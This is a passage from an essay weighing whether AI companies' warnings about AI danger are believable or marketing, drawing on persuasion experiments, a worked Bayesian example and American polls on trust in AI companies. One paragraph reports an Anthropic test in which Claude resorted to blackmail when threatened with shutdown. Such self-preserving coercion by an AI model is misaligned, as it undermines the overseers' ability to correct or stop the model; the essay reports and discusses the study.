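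Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied what listeners infer about a speaker in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, Wood (1978) writes that participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The description was balanced, so participants started out neutral. They then read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always argued for protecting the river. The researchers varied what participants knew about him. Some learned whether he had previously sided with industry or environmentalists. Others learned whether he was speaking to the company's workers or to environmentalists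 and business people who depended on tourism.

The candidate was more persuasive when his background or his audience gave him a reason to say the opposite. When he said what participants expected, the kind of bias they suspected affected how they saw him:

- If he had a history with environmentalists, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts. Eagly and colleagues called this a knowledge bias.
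- If he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear, and they rated him as insincere. This is a reporting bias.

He lost persuasiveness in both cases, so it isn't enough for a speaker to convince people that he means what he says.

This distinction is useful for understanding warnings from AI companies because a warning can go against one expected bias and confirm the other. Listeners may expect a chief executive to play down the dangers of his product, and be impressed when he doesn't. But they may also expect someone who has spent a career among colleagues who think AI will transform the world to overestimate its power. A warning that AI could take over the internet would fit that expectation. Resigning from a company removes much of the reason to suspect a reporting bias, but listeners may still suspect that years with those colleagues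 led the person to overestimate AI.

The effect also has limits. Wood lists about nine earlier studies with similar results, but also some that didn't find the predicted results. In one of these, by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. Few early researchers checked whether participants had expected the speaker to take a particular side. Wood also suspected that the effect would fail when a message was very far from what listeners already believed. Listeners might then look for a reason other than the facts to explain the speaker's position. Many people probably find the idea of AI causing human extinction that far-fetched, and they could easily assume that a speaker who warns of it wants publicity.

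### Whether AI companies' warnings are marketing

There are good reasons to think that warnings hurt the AI companies that give them. They invite regulation and put off customers. If a product later causes harm, a company that warned about it will also find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Rob Walker argued in Fast Company Middle East that AI companies are damaging their own brands. He wrote that Apple, Google and Netflix changed how people live by promising something wonderful, and he asked readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a talk about how it might destroy attention spans. On this view, no competent marketing department would have chosen the message, which is a reason to think that the people giving it believe it.

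The most direct denial that such warnings are marketing came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic made headlines in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon is a more credible source on this than Anthropic because he was leaving the company and criticising what it does.

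The best-known advocate of the opposite view is Sam Altman, who called Anthropic's announcement that it would hold back Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". But Altman was talking about a competitor's product, and a listener who discounts Anthropic's warning because Anthropic sells AI should discount his remark for the same reason. OpenAI also restricted its own security tool soon afterwards, which weakens his point, because OpenAI was either doing the same kind of marketing or had found that such tools do call for caution.

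Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the criticism more broadly in his letter *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*. He blames leading AI companies for much of the hype about danger. He thinks they want their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful, for example when they compare it to nuclear weapons. He also mentions the temptation to spread fear, either for publicity or to get governments to pass laws that hold back competing products such as open-source AI.

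Ng's example of hype is an Anthropic study in which the company's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. Ng writes that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the model into a corner, but news coverage left many people thinking the blackmail had happened naturally. He thinks such tests are important and mainly criticizes the reporting. The example shows how a company's safety research can become alarming publicity, but it doesn't show that the company intended this.

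Ng also gives some of the best evidence that warnings hurt AI companies. He cites a survey from the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it. Among those who rarely use it, 70% give trust as a reason. Local protests stopped Google from building a data centre in Indiana, and Ng worries that public anger will lead to laws that hold back AI. A warning can still be profitable for Anthropic, because the company that gives it gets most of the attention, while the resulting distrust harms the whole industry.

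In October, Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answered Coxon with a subtler version of the argument. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) said that a warning can be both sincere and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that much only for an immensely powerful technology. He joked that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the speakers intend it.

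Serazio's argument doesn't require anyone to lie, so evidence that researchers are truly frightened doesn't refute it. But a warning can help to sell shares even if the danger is real. Its effect on sales is a reason for doubt only if the prospect of sales makes companies warn when they otherwise wouldn't, or makes their staff too ready to believe in the danger. Serazio says we should be wary of the latest panic because leading researchers and executives used very similar language in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The letter could equally suggest that the warnings don't depend on the planned share sales, although AI companies needed investors in 2023 too.

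The companies' advertisements don't fit well with the idea that fear attracts ordinary customers, because we would expect them to mention extinction if it sold subscriptions. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Others showed AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Around the time of the warnings about security tools, Walker got an email from ChatGPT suggesting that he use it to draft a kind text asking to reschedule a meeting. Fear may still appeal to investors, or to governments and large companies that want the most powerful security tools, and these people read the announcements more closely than the advertisements.

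The limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would apply to the most capable systems, so they would affect the leading companies first. That also makes the proposal hard to explain as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals. The company in front would lose most from such a limit, and a company slightly behind could gain. How far a proposal goes against a company's interest therefore depends on the company's position in the race, which most of the public doesn't follow.

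Whether a warning goes against the speaker's interest is better judged case by case, by looking at what the speaker gives up. Companies gave up little by signing the 2023 statement on extinction, because it asked for nothing specific from them. Anthropic gave up some revenue by withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, although it also published prices for approved users. OpenAI said in November that it had paused work on its most capable models and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which would be a clear sacrifice if outsiders could confirm its size. The content of the warning also matters. A company that says "our model is so skilled that it is dangerous" is flattering its engineers. Saying "our safeguards failed and we didn't notice for a month" admits incompetence, which is much closer to Napolitano asking for harsher sentences.

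### How the suspected motive changes belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this dispute. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger from a new AI system is high. She then hears a warning. Let *a* be the probability that this speaker would warn if the danger were high, and *b* the probability that the speaker would warn if it were low. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her belief should become

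*P*(high danger, given the warning) = 0.3*a* ÷ (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

| What she thinks of the speaker | *a* | *b* | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| A company that profits from fear | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| A company that loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81% |

In a hypothetical group of 100 such systems, 30 have a high danger and 70 have a low one. The neutral expert would warn about 24 of the dangerous systems and 14 of the others, so 63% of the expert's warnings would be right. The company that profits from fear would warn about the same 24 dangerous systems but also about 42 of the others, so only 36% of its warnings would be right. The company that loses by warning would warn about only 15 of the dangerous systems and, on average, 3.5 of the others, so 81% of its warnings would be right.

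The listener starts with the same belief and hears the same words in each case. Two people could even disagree in this way about a single company, if one thinks that fear sells and the other thinks it drives customers away. After the warning, the first would put the chance of high danger at 36% and the second at 81%, although they agreed beforehand and both reasoned correctly. The company that loses by warning is more convincing than the neutral expert because it so rarely raises a false alarm, even though it is less reliable at reporting real dangers.

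Many people are probably unsure what a company's motive is. If a listener thinks a company is equally likely to profit from fear or to lose by warning, its warning raises her belief in the danger to 46%. A company that profits from fear would issue a warning in 66 cases out of 100, and one that loses by warning would do so in only 18.5. After hearing the warning, she should therefore think it 78% likely (66 ÷ 84.5) that the company profits from fear. A company that warns often may make people suspect that it gains from warning, even if each warning is sincere.

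The same reasoning explains why a seller's reassurance moves people so little. The seller may be telling the truth, but it would probably say the same if the system were dangerous, because it wants to sell the system either way. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is high, and the seller would call its system safe in 90% of cases where the danger is low and 70% of cases where it is high. The reassurance should lower the listener's estimate only to 25%. If a neutral expert would give the same reassurance in 80% of low-danger cases and 20% of high-danger cases, hearing it from the expert should lower the estimate to about 10%.

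Someone who thinks fear helps an AI company's business should, to be consistent, find that company's reassurances more believable than other sellers'. If the company in the second row of the table reassured people whenever it didn't warn them, a reassurance would lower her belief to 18%. In practice, people may dismiss both the warnings and the reassurances as marketing. They can defend this if they think the company aims its warnings at investors and its reassurances at regulators, but then they need to say which audience each statement was for.

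People don't think in exact probabilities like these or update their beliefs this neatly. But the calculation matches the pattern in the experiment by Eagly and colleagues, where participants first asked themselves why the candidate had taken his position and then decided how much to believe him.

### Motives that companies state

Companies also tell the public why they hold a position, and audiences judge whether the stated reason is the real one. In *How Organizational Motives and Communications Affect Public Trust in Organizations* (2009), Bart Terwel, Fieke Harinck and colleagues studied this in the case of carbon capture and storage, which takes carbon dioxide from power plants and stores it underground.

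They began with a survey of 264 Dutch people, each of whom answered questions about one real organisation, either an environmental group or an industrial company. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.02 for the environmental groups and 4.27 for the companies. Respondents thought both were equally competent (4.67 and 4.65), but that the environmental groups acted mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves. Once the researchers took these suspected motives into account, the remaining difference in trust was not statistically significant.

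In an experiment, 78 students at Leiden University read part of a report in favour of carbon capture, attributed to either environmental groups or industrial organisations. It argued either that the technology would reduce acidification, an environmental benefit, or that it would help Dutch exports. Other students had rated the two arguments as equally credible without knowing the source. Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument suited the source (environmental groups on the environment, or industry on exports) and 3.55 when it didn't. The difference (*d* of about 0.45) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Honesty ratings showed the same pattern more clearly, at 4.13 and 3.45.

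Another 51 students read arguments only from industrial organisations. Average trust was 2.84 when the organisations gave two environmental arguments, 3.84 when they gave two economic ones, and 4.10 when they gave one of each. So mentioning the environment didn't lower trust when the organisations also gave an economic argument. The difference between the environmental and the economic arguments is about one standard deviation, although with around 17 students in each group the true effect could be much smaller. Terwel and colleagues measured how much the students trusted the organisations and how honest they thought them, but not whether the students became more willing to accept carbon capture.

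Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found something similar in consumer research. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), they varied whether people noticed that a company would benefit from its good works, and what motive the company gave in public. People rated the company lowest when its benefit was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Admitting the benefit reduced the damage. The effect was strongest when people thought about the reasons for the company's behaviour before rating it. Coppock (2003), summarising the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, concluded that a company that benefits may do best to say so openly.

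These results are consistent with the older experiments, even though Napolitano gained by saying something unexpected and Terwel's industrial organisations gained by saying what everyone expected. Napolitano's conclusion went against his interest, whereas the industrial organisations always argued for a technology that people thought they would profit from. Only their stated reason changed, and an environmental reason looked like a cover for the commercial one. A speaker can therefore become more believable by arguing against his own interest, but he may look dishonest if he gives an unselfish reason for a conclusion that benefits him.

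Terwel and colleagues apply this to the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell planned to sink in the deep sea in 1995. Shell told the public that the environmental risks were negligible. Greenpeace replied that Shell had chosen sinking because it was cheaper, and public opposition forced the company to drop the plan. Terwel and colleagues think more people would have accepted Shell's case if the company had admitted that sinking the structure would save money. This is plausible, but a single case can't confirm it, and some opponents may have objected to dumping waste in the sea whatever Shell's reasons were.

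Admitting a commercial motive is riskier for an AI company than it was for the industrial organisations, because the students already assumed that industry wanted money. Many people who hear an AI warning have not considered that it might be good for business. If Anthropic told them that its warnings also attract investors, they might think the company more honest but believe the warnings less, because they would now know that it profits from fear. In the example above, someone who had thought that warnings only cost the company money would go from 81% to 36% belief in the warning. Amodei's September essay mentioned that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, but it did not say that the company stands to gain from its warnings.

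### Tobacco companies' advertisements against smoking

Since the 1980s, tobacco companies have run programmes telling teenagers not to smoke, which seems to go against their own interest because it turns away future customers. Researchers who studied these programmes concluded that they were not meant to reduce smoking. According to *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris, such programmes improved the industry's image, held off effective tobacco laws and gave companies a defence in court. They also drew money away from campaigns that worked, such as those that attacked the industry directly.

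In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 832 pupils aged 14 to 17 at a California high school to watch one of three sets of five advertisements. One set contained anti-smoking ads from the tobacco companies Philip Morris or Lorillard. Another contained anti-smoking ads from the American Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit. The third was about drunk driving.

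The pupils rated the tobacco companies' advertisements less favourably than the foundation's. None of the sets of advertisements affected how many pupils intended to smoke. But pupils who had seen the companies' advertisements came away with a more favourable attitude to tobacco companies.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the source, because the advertisements differed in content as well as in sponsor. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025) describes Philip Morris's campaign as avoiding mention of the health consequences and presenting smoking as something for grown-ups. The company's advertisement was among the least effective in that study too, and participants disliked its use of romance and humour. Internal industry documents suggest that these weaknesses were deliberate. The companies never evaluated whether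 the advertisements reduced smoking among young people, and tracked media coverage and their corporate image instead.

Results may be worse outside the laboratory. RT Magazine's *Anti-Smoking Ads Encourage Smoking* (2006) reported a study in the American Journal of Public Health that found tobacco companies' anti-smoking advertisements aimed at young people did not reduce teenage smoking and might increase it. After the companies ran advertisements aimed at parents, students were often more likely to smoke. Brian Flay, one of the researchers, said the companies aimed to get customers. Henriksen and colleagues found no increase in the intention to smoke, but they asked immediately after a single viewing, so they could have missed a slower effect.

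Philip Morris's advertisements left out what cigarettes do to the body, whereas Amodei and Altman describe in some detail what they fear AI could do. Their warnings also give regulators something to act on, which the tobacco campaigns aimed to prevent. But like the advertisements, the warnings may benefit a company even among people who take no notice of the danger. Walker thinks AI companies issue warnings partly to show off how responsible they are, and the evidence from the California pupils suggests that this can work. People might hear a warning about AI, worry no more than before, and still conclude that the company giving it can be trusted with the technology.

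## Experiments that vary who delivers a message about AI

The experiments described so far used messages about courts, drugs, food, carbon capture and cigarettes. Most experiments with messages about AI vary what the message says and keep the speaker the same. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes one by Menon and Zhang, in which people read forecasts of when AI would take over human work. Any forecast made them more aware of the risk, but only a forecast for 2060 made them more worried about losing jobs, perhaps because nearer dates seemed less believable. Bilandzic, Bürger and colleagues (2026) gave 862 people in Germany a news-style article that stressed either the risks of AI or its progress.

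Other experiments change the speaker and the words together. In Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts each read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a journalist at WIRED. If Russell's readers had ended up more worried than Joy's, either Russell's reputation or his argument could have been the cause.

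Very few researchers have kept a message about AI fixed and changed only its source. No published experiment seems to compare the chief executive of an AI company with a recently resigned employee, a general or a religious leader as messengers.

### Six sources on Weibo

The most relevant experiment took place in China in April 2026 and is described in a public dataset, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026). The researchers recruited 638 adults from an online panel and kept 635 after checking for careless answers. Each person saw a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, describing either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk of AI. The post appeared to come from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or science influencers. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds before continuing.

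Participants then rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. The credibility rating measures belief in the warning, and the rating of trust in AI comes closest to measuring trust in the product. The description lists no questions about whether AI companies are honest or should manage the danger.

Zhang's description states no results, and the paper based on the data doesn't seem to have come out yet. We can still work out what the experiment is able to detect. About 106 people read a post from each source. For a comparison of two groups of that size, the smallest difference that researchers would find 80% of the time, at the usual 5% level of significance, is

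*d* = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 106) ≈ 0.38

The square root is the standard error of the estimate. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For that to happen four times out of five, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors further from zero, or 2.8 in total.

A difference of 0.38 is large for this subject. Doctors in Kesselheim's study rated company-funded trials 0.2 to 0.25 lower than trials with no named funder. If Chinese readers discount a company's warning by 0.2, this experiment would miss the effect about 70% of the time. When it did detect the effect, its estimate would be too high, because only estimates above about 0.27 would be statistically significant.

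Six sources also make 15 possible pairs. If the source made no difference and the researchers tested every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons, they would have more than a one in three chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Correcting for this raises the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 0.5. Planning a single comparison in advance would work better. Comparing the AI companies with the other five sources combined would detect a difference of about 0.3, although those five include governments, influencers and an AI, so their average is a questionable benchmark for independent sources.

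The experiment is weakest at testing whether the source matters more for invisible risks, which people presumably find harder to check for themselves. This may be its most interesting question, but each combination of source and risk has only about 53 readers. The researchers could expect to detect a difference only if the gap between companies and scientists were at least about 0.77 larger for one kind of risk than for the other.

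Every post described a risk, so a low rating for the companies wouldn't show whether readers suspected them of exaggerating or distrusted anything a company posts.

### Scientists and journalists in the United States

A larger American experiment did publish its results. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used data from 2,142 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group read nothing. The others read one of two short texts:

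- The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies.
- The negative text said that building AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland.

Half the readers of each text learned that the information came from scientists, and the other half that it came from a news article. The wording was otherwise nearly identical. The table shows how far each version moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from −100 to 100.

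| Answer | Positive, scientists | Positive, news | Negative, scientists | Negative, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| I will use chatbots more | −1.8 | +0.8 | −9.4 | −9.2 |
| I prefer an ordinary fridge to one with AI | −16.8 | −7.7 | +4.2 | +4.1 |

The content of the text affected readers' answers much more than its source did. On the environmental question, readers of the positive and negative texts ended up about 50 points apart, a *d* of nearly 0.9. Changing the source made a difference of at most 2 points, a *d* of less than 0.04. With about 430 people in each group, a true source effect much above *d* = 0.15 is unlikely.

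The source made a statistically significant difference only to the question about fridges, where the positive text worked better when it came from scientists. This is probably a coincidence. Brodeur and colleagues report 14 outcomes, and comparing the two sources on each, once for the positive text and once for the negative, gives 28 comparisons. We would expect one or two of these to reach significance by chance. Chance could also easily explain the difference in the answers about regulation, where the negative text had a significant effect when it came from scientists but not when it came from the news. The two effects differ by only 4.3 points.

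The result is surprising because participants had said beforehand that they trusted scientists far more than the news media. In the control group, average trust in information from scientists was 74 out of 100, compared with 47 for the news media. In the Yale experiment, the trusted sources changed opinions much more than the distrusted ones. But the gap in trust between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* was far wider, and readers in 2025 may have assumed, correctly, that the journalists were reporting what scientists had found. Both of the 2025 texts also gave exact figures, which can make a claim convincing regardless of who delivers it. Brodeur and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier experiment on home heating, where people's choices depended on how the message was framed but not on who delivered it.

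The environmental question measures belief in the message, and the questions about chatbots and fridges measure willingness to use the product. Support for stricter rules is related to trust in companies to manage the danger, but someone can want stricter rules just because the danger now seems bigger. The methods section also lists the messenger's perceived credibility as an outcome, but the paper gives no results for it. The researchers planned to test whether the texts' effects depended on readers' trust in scientists and the news media, but left that for later. This would be worth doing, because readers who trust scientists but distrust journalists are the most likely to react to the source.

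Neither source had an obvious financial interest in whether AI harms the environment, so the experiment didn't test whether such an interest makes people discount a claim. The results do suggest that people can trust one source much more than another in general and still believe the same claim equally from either. A poll showing that Americans trust university researchers more than AI companies therefore doesn't establish that they would believe the same warning less if it came from a company.

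### Experts, influencers and AI as the source

*Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier Chinese experiment in which 102 students saw mock Weibo posts criticising AI. Some posts appeared to come from experts, and others from popular accounts without relevant expertise. After each post, the students rated how useful and easy to use AI is. They rated AI as slightly more useful after criticism from experts (4.77 out of 7) than after criticism from the popular accounts (4.58), a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations (*d*).

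The researchers suggest that students distrusted the experts and so moved away from what the experts said. That is possible, but the students never said whether they believed the posts, and the question was about the product. A student could accept an expert's criticism and still take the expert's interest in AI as a sign that it is useful. The experts and the others also seem to have posted different texts. The researchers chose 24 posts written by ChatGPT and gave two to each of 12 accounts. They don't mention swapping the texts between accounts for different students, and if they didn't, the experts may have had the milder complaints.

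The pool of experts included executives of leading AI companies, academic scientists, and professionals who regularly recommended AI products. Liu and colleagues combined them because they all know the subject, so the study tests competence. A study of conflicts of interest would have to separate the executives from the scientists.

Zhang's experiment also had an AI as a source. Two studies on other topics give some idea of whether people would believe an AI that warns them about AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read arguments about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. Arguments labeled as written by an AI were no less persuasive than those labeled as written by a human expert. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* combines two experiments with 599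 people in China, who trusted disaster warnings more when they came from the government than when they came from an AI.

These results are compatible because the American study measured how far opinions moved and the Chinese one measured trust. The American participants could have trusted the AI less and still found its argument good. Participants in the disaster experiments also had more reason to rely on the source, since a flood warning gives people little else to evaluate. Most warnings about advanced AI are more like flood warnings in this respect. When the government and the AI disagreed about a disaster, participants tended to follow the more serious warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people treat AI risk the same way, a frightening warning could influence them even when they find the speaker less credible than someone offering reassurance.

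### What Chinese results can say about other countries

When Zhang's results appear, the ranking of the six sources probably won't apply in Europe or America, because how credible people find a post from a government or a company depends on how much they already trusted it, which varies between countries. In an American poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody. Several of these sources have no equivalent in the Chinese experiment.

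The same source may also mean different things to Chinese and American readers. A Chinese reader may assume that a large company wouldn't publish a warning the authorities disliked, and so hardly see the company and the government as separate sources. An American reader is more likely to have heard people suspect AI companies of warning about danger to sell shares or shape regulation. A reader who hasn't heard this wouldn't distrust a company's Weibo post for that reason.

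How much we can learn about other countries therefore depends on the results. If readers in China believed the companies as much as the scientists, this could be because they trust companies, and we would learn little about a country where people don't. If they believed the companies less, even though people trust AI companies more in China than in the United States, we would expect the gap to be at least as large in the United States. But even this inference isn't safe, because people who think AI companies hide bad news may find a warning from one more believable.

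The relation between trust and belief within the Chinese sample may be a better guide to results in other countries than the averages. Because participants rated their trust in AI before reading, anyone with the dataset can check whether the companies' posts did worse among participants with little trust. If they did, the companies' disadvantage might be larger in less trusting countries. But the least trusting third would include only about 35 readers for each source, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.67. Trust in AI is also an imperfect substitute for trust in AI companies, which participants apparently didn't rate.

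### The missing experiment

None of these studies has the four groups needed to compare an AI company's warnings and reassurances with those of an independent source. In such an experiment, the warning and the reassurance should be about the same danger. For example, a researcher could report tests showing that a new model can, or cannot, break into a hospital's computers without help.

The pattern of answers would narrow down why people believe or doubt the company:

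| What readers think | Company's warning, compared with the same warning from an independent source | Company's reassurance, compared with the same reassurance from an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are generally dishonest | Less believable | Less believable |
| Companies hide dangers to protect sales | As believable or more | Less believable |
| Companies exaggerate dangers for publicity or favourable laws | Less believable | About as believable, or slightly less |
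| People at AI companies sincerely overestimate AI | Less believable | As believable or more |

The last two beliefs would be hard to tell apart from these answers alone, and a mixture of beliefs would be even harder to recognise. In the invented example from the previous section, a company's warning left the listener at 36% if she thought the company profited from fear and at 81% if she thought it was hurt by warning. If half the public held each view, the average would be 58.5%, close to the 63% for a neutral expert. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the source hardly mattered, although it had greatly changed everyone's answer.

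The experiment therefore has to ask people why they think the speaker made the statement. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) offers a model. In this poll, 43% of Americans said that regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public. A similar question about warnings could list more specific motives. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) lists three that critics suspect: advertising the product's power, distracting people from present harms, and getting laws that shut out competitors. A former technology executive quoted in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds fundraising and ego. The list should also include honest worry, and people should be able to choose several answers, since a speaker can be honestly worried and also want to raise money.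 A separate question should ask whether the statement will help or hurt the company.

The order of the questions matters. Asking about the messenger's motives first could make readers suspicious when they weren't before. If researchers ask about motives last, people who have just rejected a warning may invent a bad motive to justify rejecting it. Researchers could randomize the order to see whether it changes the answers.

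Measuring whether readers suspect a motive doesn't prove that the suspicion caused their disbelief. To show that, researchers would have to change the suspicion by giving some readers a fact that bears on it. Alexander argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. If readers who learned this believed the warning more and were less likely to call it a sales pitch, that would be good evidence that the suspicion had made readers doubt the warning.

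Readers may assume that an independent source, such as a university scientist, knows less about an unreleased model than the company's staff do, so the text could say that the scientist had the same access to it. A departing employee would make an even cleaner comparison, because the researchers could keep the person, her experience and her words the same, and change only whether she still works at the company. Jacob Coxon's resignation is a realistic example. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and his post denying that fears about AI were a marketing stunt had more than 24 million views. Some readers will suspect a former employee of holding a grudge or wanting attention, so the questions about motive should cover both. Generals and religious leaders would test something different, since they have no AI to sell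 but probably know less about it.

After reading, participants would answer a separate question for each of the four judgements. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports an American experiment on the content and source of media messages that used support for regulation as its outcome. That measure can't replace these questions, because people may support regulation either because they believe a company's warning or because they think the company is lying. It would also be worth asking participants again four weeks later whether the danger is real, in case they have forgotten who warned them.

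The basic version needs just over 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.2 between the discounts for warnings and for reassurances, and each additional speaker, such as the departing employee, adds another 1,568. Brodeur and colleagues paid their participants 75 cents each. At that rate, the basic version would cost about $2,350, not counting the website's fees. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that citing warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. A sample just large enough for the whole country would be too small to study such political differences.

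## Polls on trust in AI companies and belief in their warnings

Nobody has run that experiment, so polls are the main evidence on how people react to AI companies' warnings. American polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that few people trust the companies and most worry about what AI might do. People can fear a technology for reasons they didn't learn from its makers, so the two findings are compatible even though the companies give many of the warnings.

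### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Anthropic, itself an AI company, commissioned the largest of these surveys (Anthropic, 2026). The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, compared with 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

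Publishing the low figure for AI companies seems to go against Anthropic's interest, but the figure also supports policies the company favours. Anthropic wants mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous systems, and it mentions both proposals alongside the results. It also chose which findings to highlight. The figure is still believable, because pollsters with no commercial interest in the result have found similar distrust.

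Anthropic gives a margin of sampling error of 0.6 percentage points, but YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys online. They may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of opinion on AI and excluded all polls of volunteers. He mentions one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

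The Quinnipiac University Poll avoids this problem by calling random telephone numbers. In September 2026, it found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some. Another 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all.

Anthropic and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the 15% and the 24% don't show that trust rose between the two surveys. Anthropic asked who should make decisions, and someone who considers a company honest may still not want it to decide how the whole country uses AI. Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders without specifying what they would be trusted to do. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November poll about major AI companies, is just as broad. Because it asks about trustworthiness "in general", respondents may average their views of the leaders' honesty, competence and intentions.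 None of the three surveys asked whether AI companies or their leaders tell the truth about danger.

Many respondents are also judging people they hardly know. In a poll published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 26% had a favourable opinion of Sam Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had none. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and 49% viewed him unfavourably. Answers about "the leaders of AI companies" may therefore depend heavily on what people think of Zuckerberg, or of rich technology executives in general. A less familiar executive could be more credible than AI leaders as a group, though Zuckerberg's ratings suggest that becoming famous doesn't guarantee credibility.

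### Who people want to check the companies

*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September.

In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

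Support for outside standards is even higher when a pollster asks about it directly. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

People support a safeguard more readily when they don't have to choose between several. A large majority accepts independent checks, but only 29% of respondents chose independent watchdogs with real power when Anthropic asked them to pick the three measures that would best ensure that AI serves humanity. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. Slowing development for the sake of safety got 27%.

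In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government to take part in developing and regulating AI, although only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. Many people apparently prefer regulation by a government they have doubts about to letting AI companies regulate themselves.

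Greater trust in the companies doesn't seem to reduce demand for government involvement either. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day both at work and in private. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and were less inclined to favor slowing development. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, slightly more than in the whole population.

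### What the Politico poll asked

On 16 September 2026, *Politico* published the poll that comes closest to measuring belief in the warnings. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown. The firm is not connected to Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs (GZERO Media, 2026).

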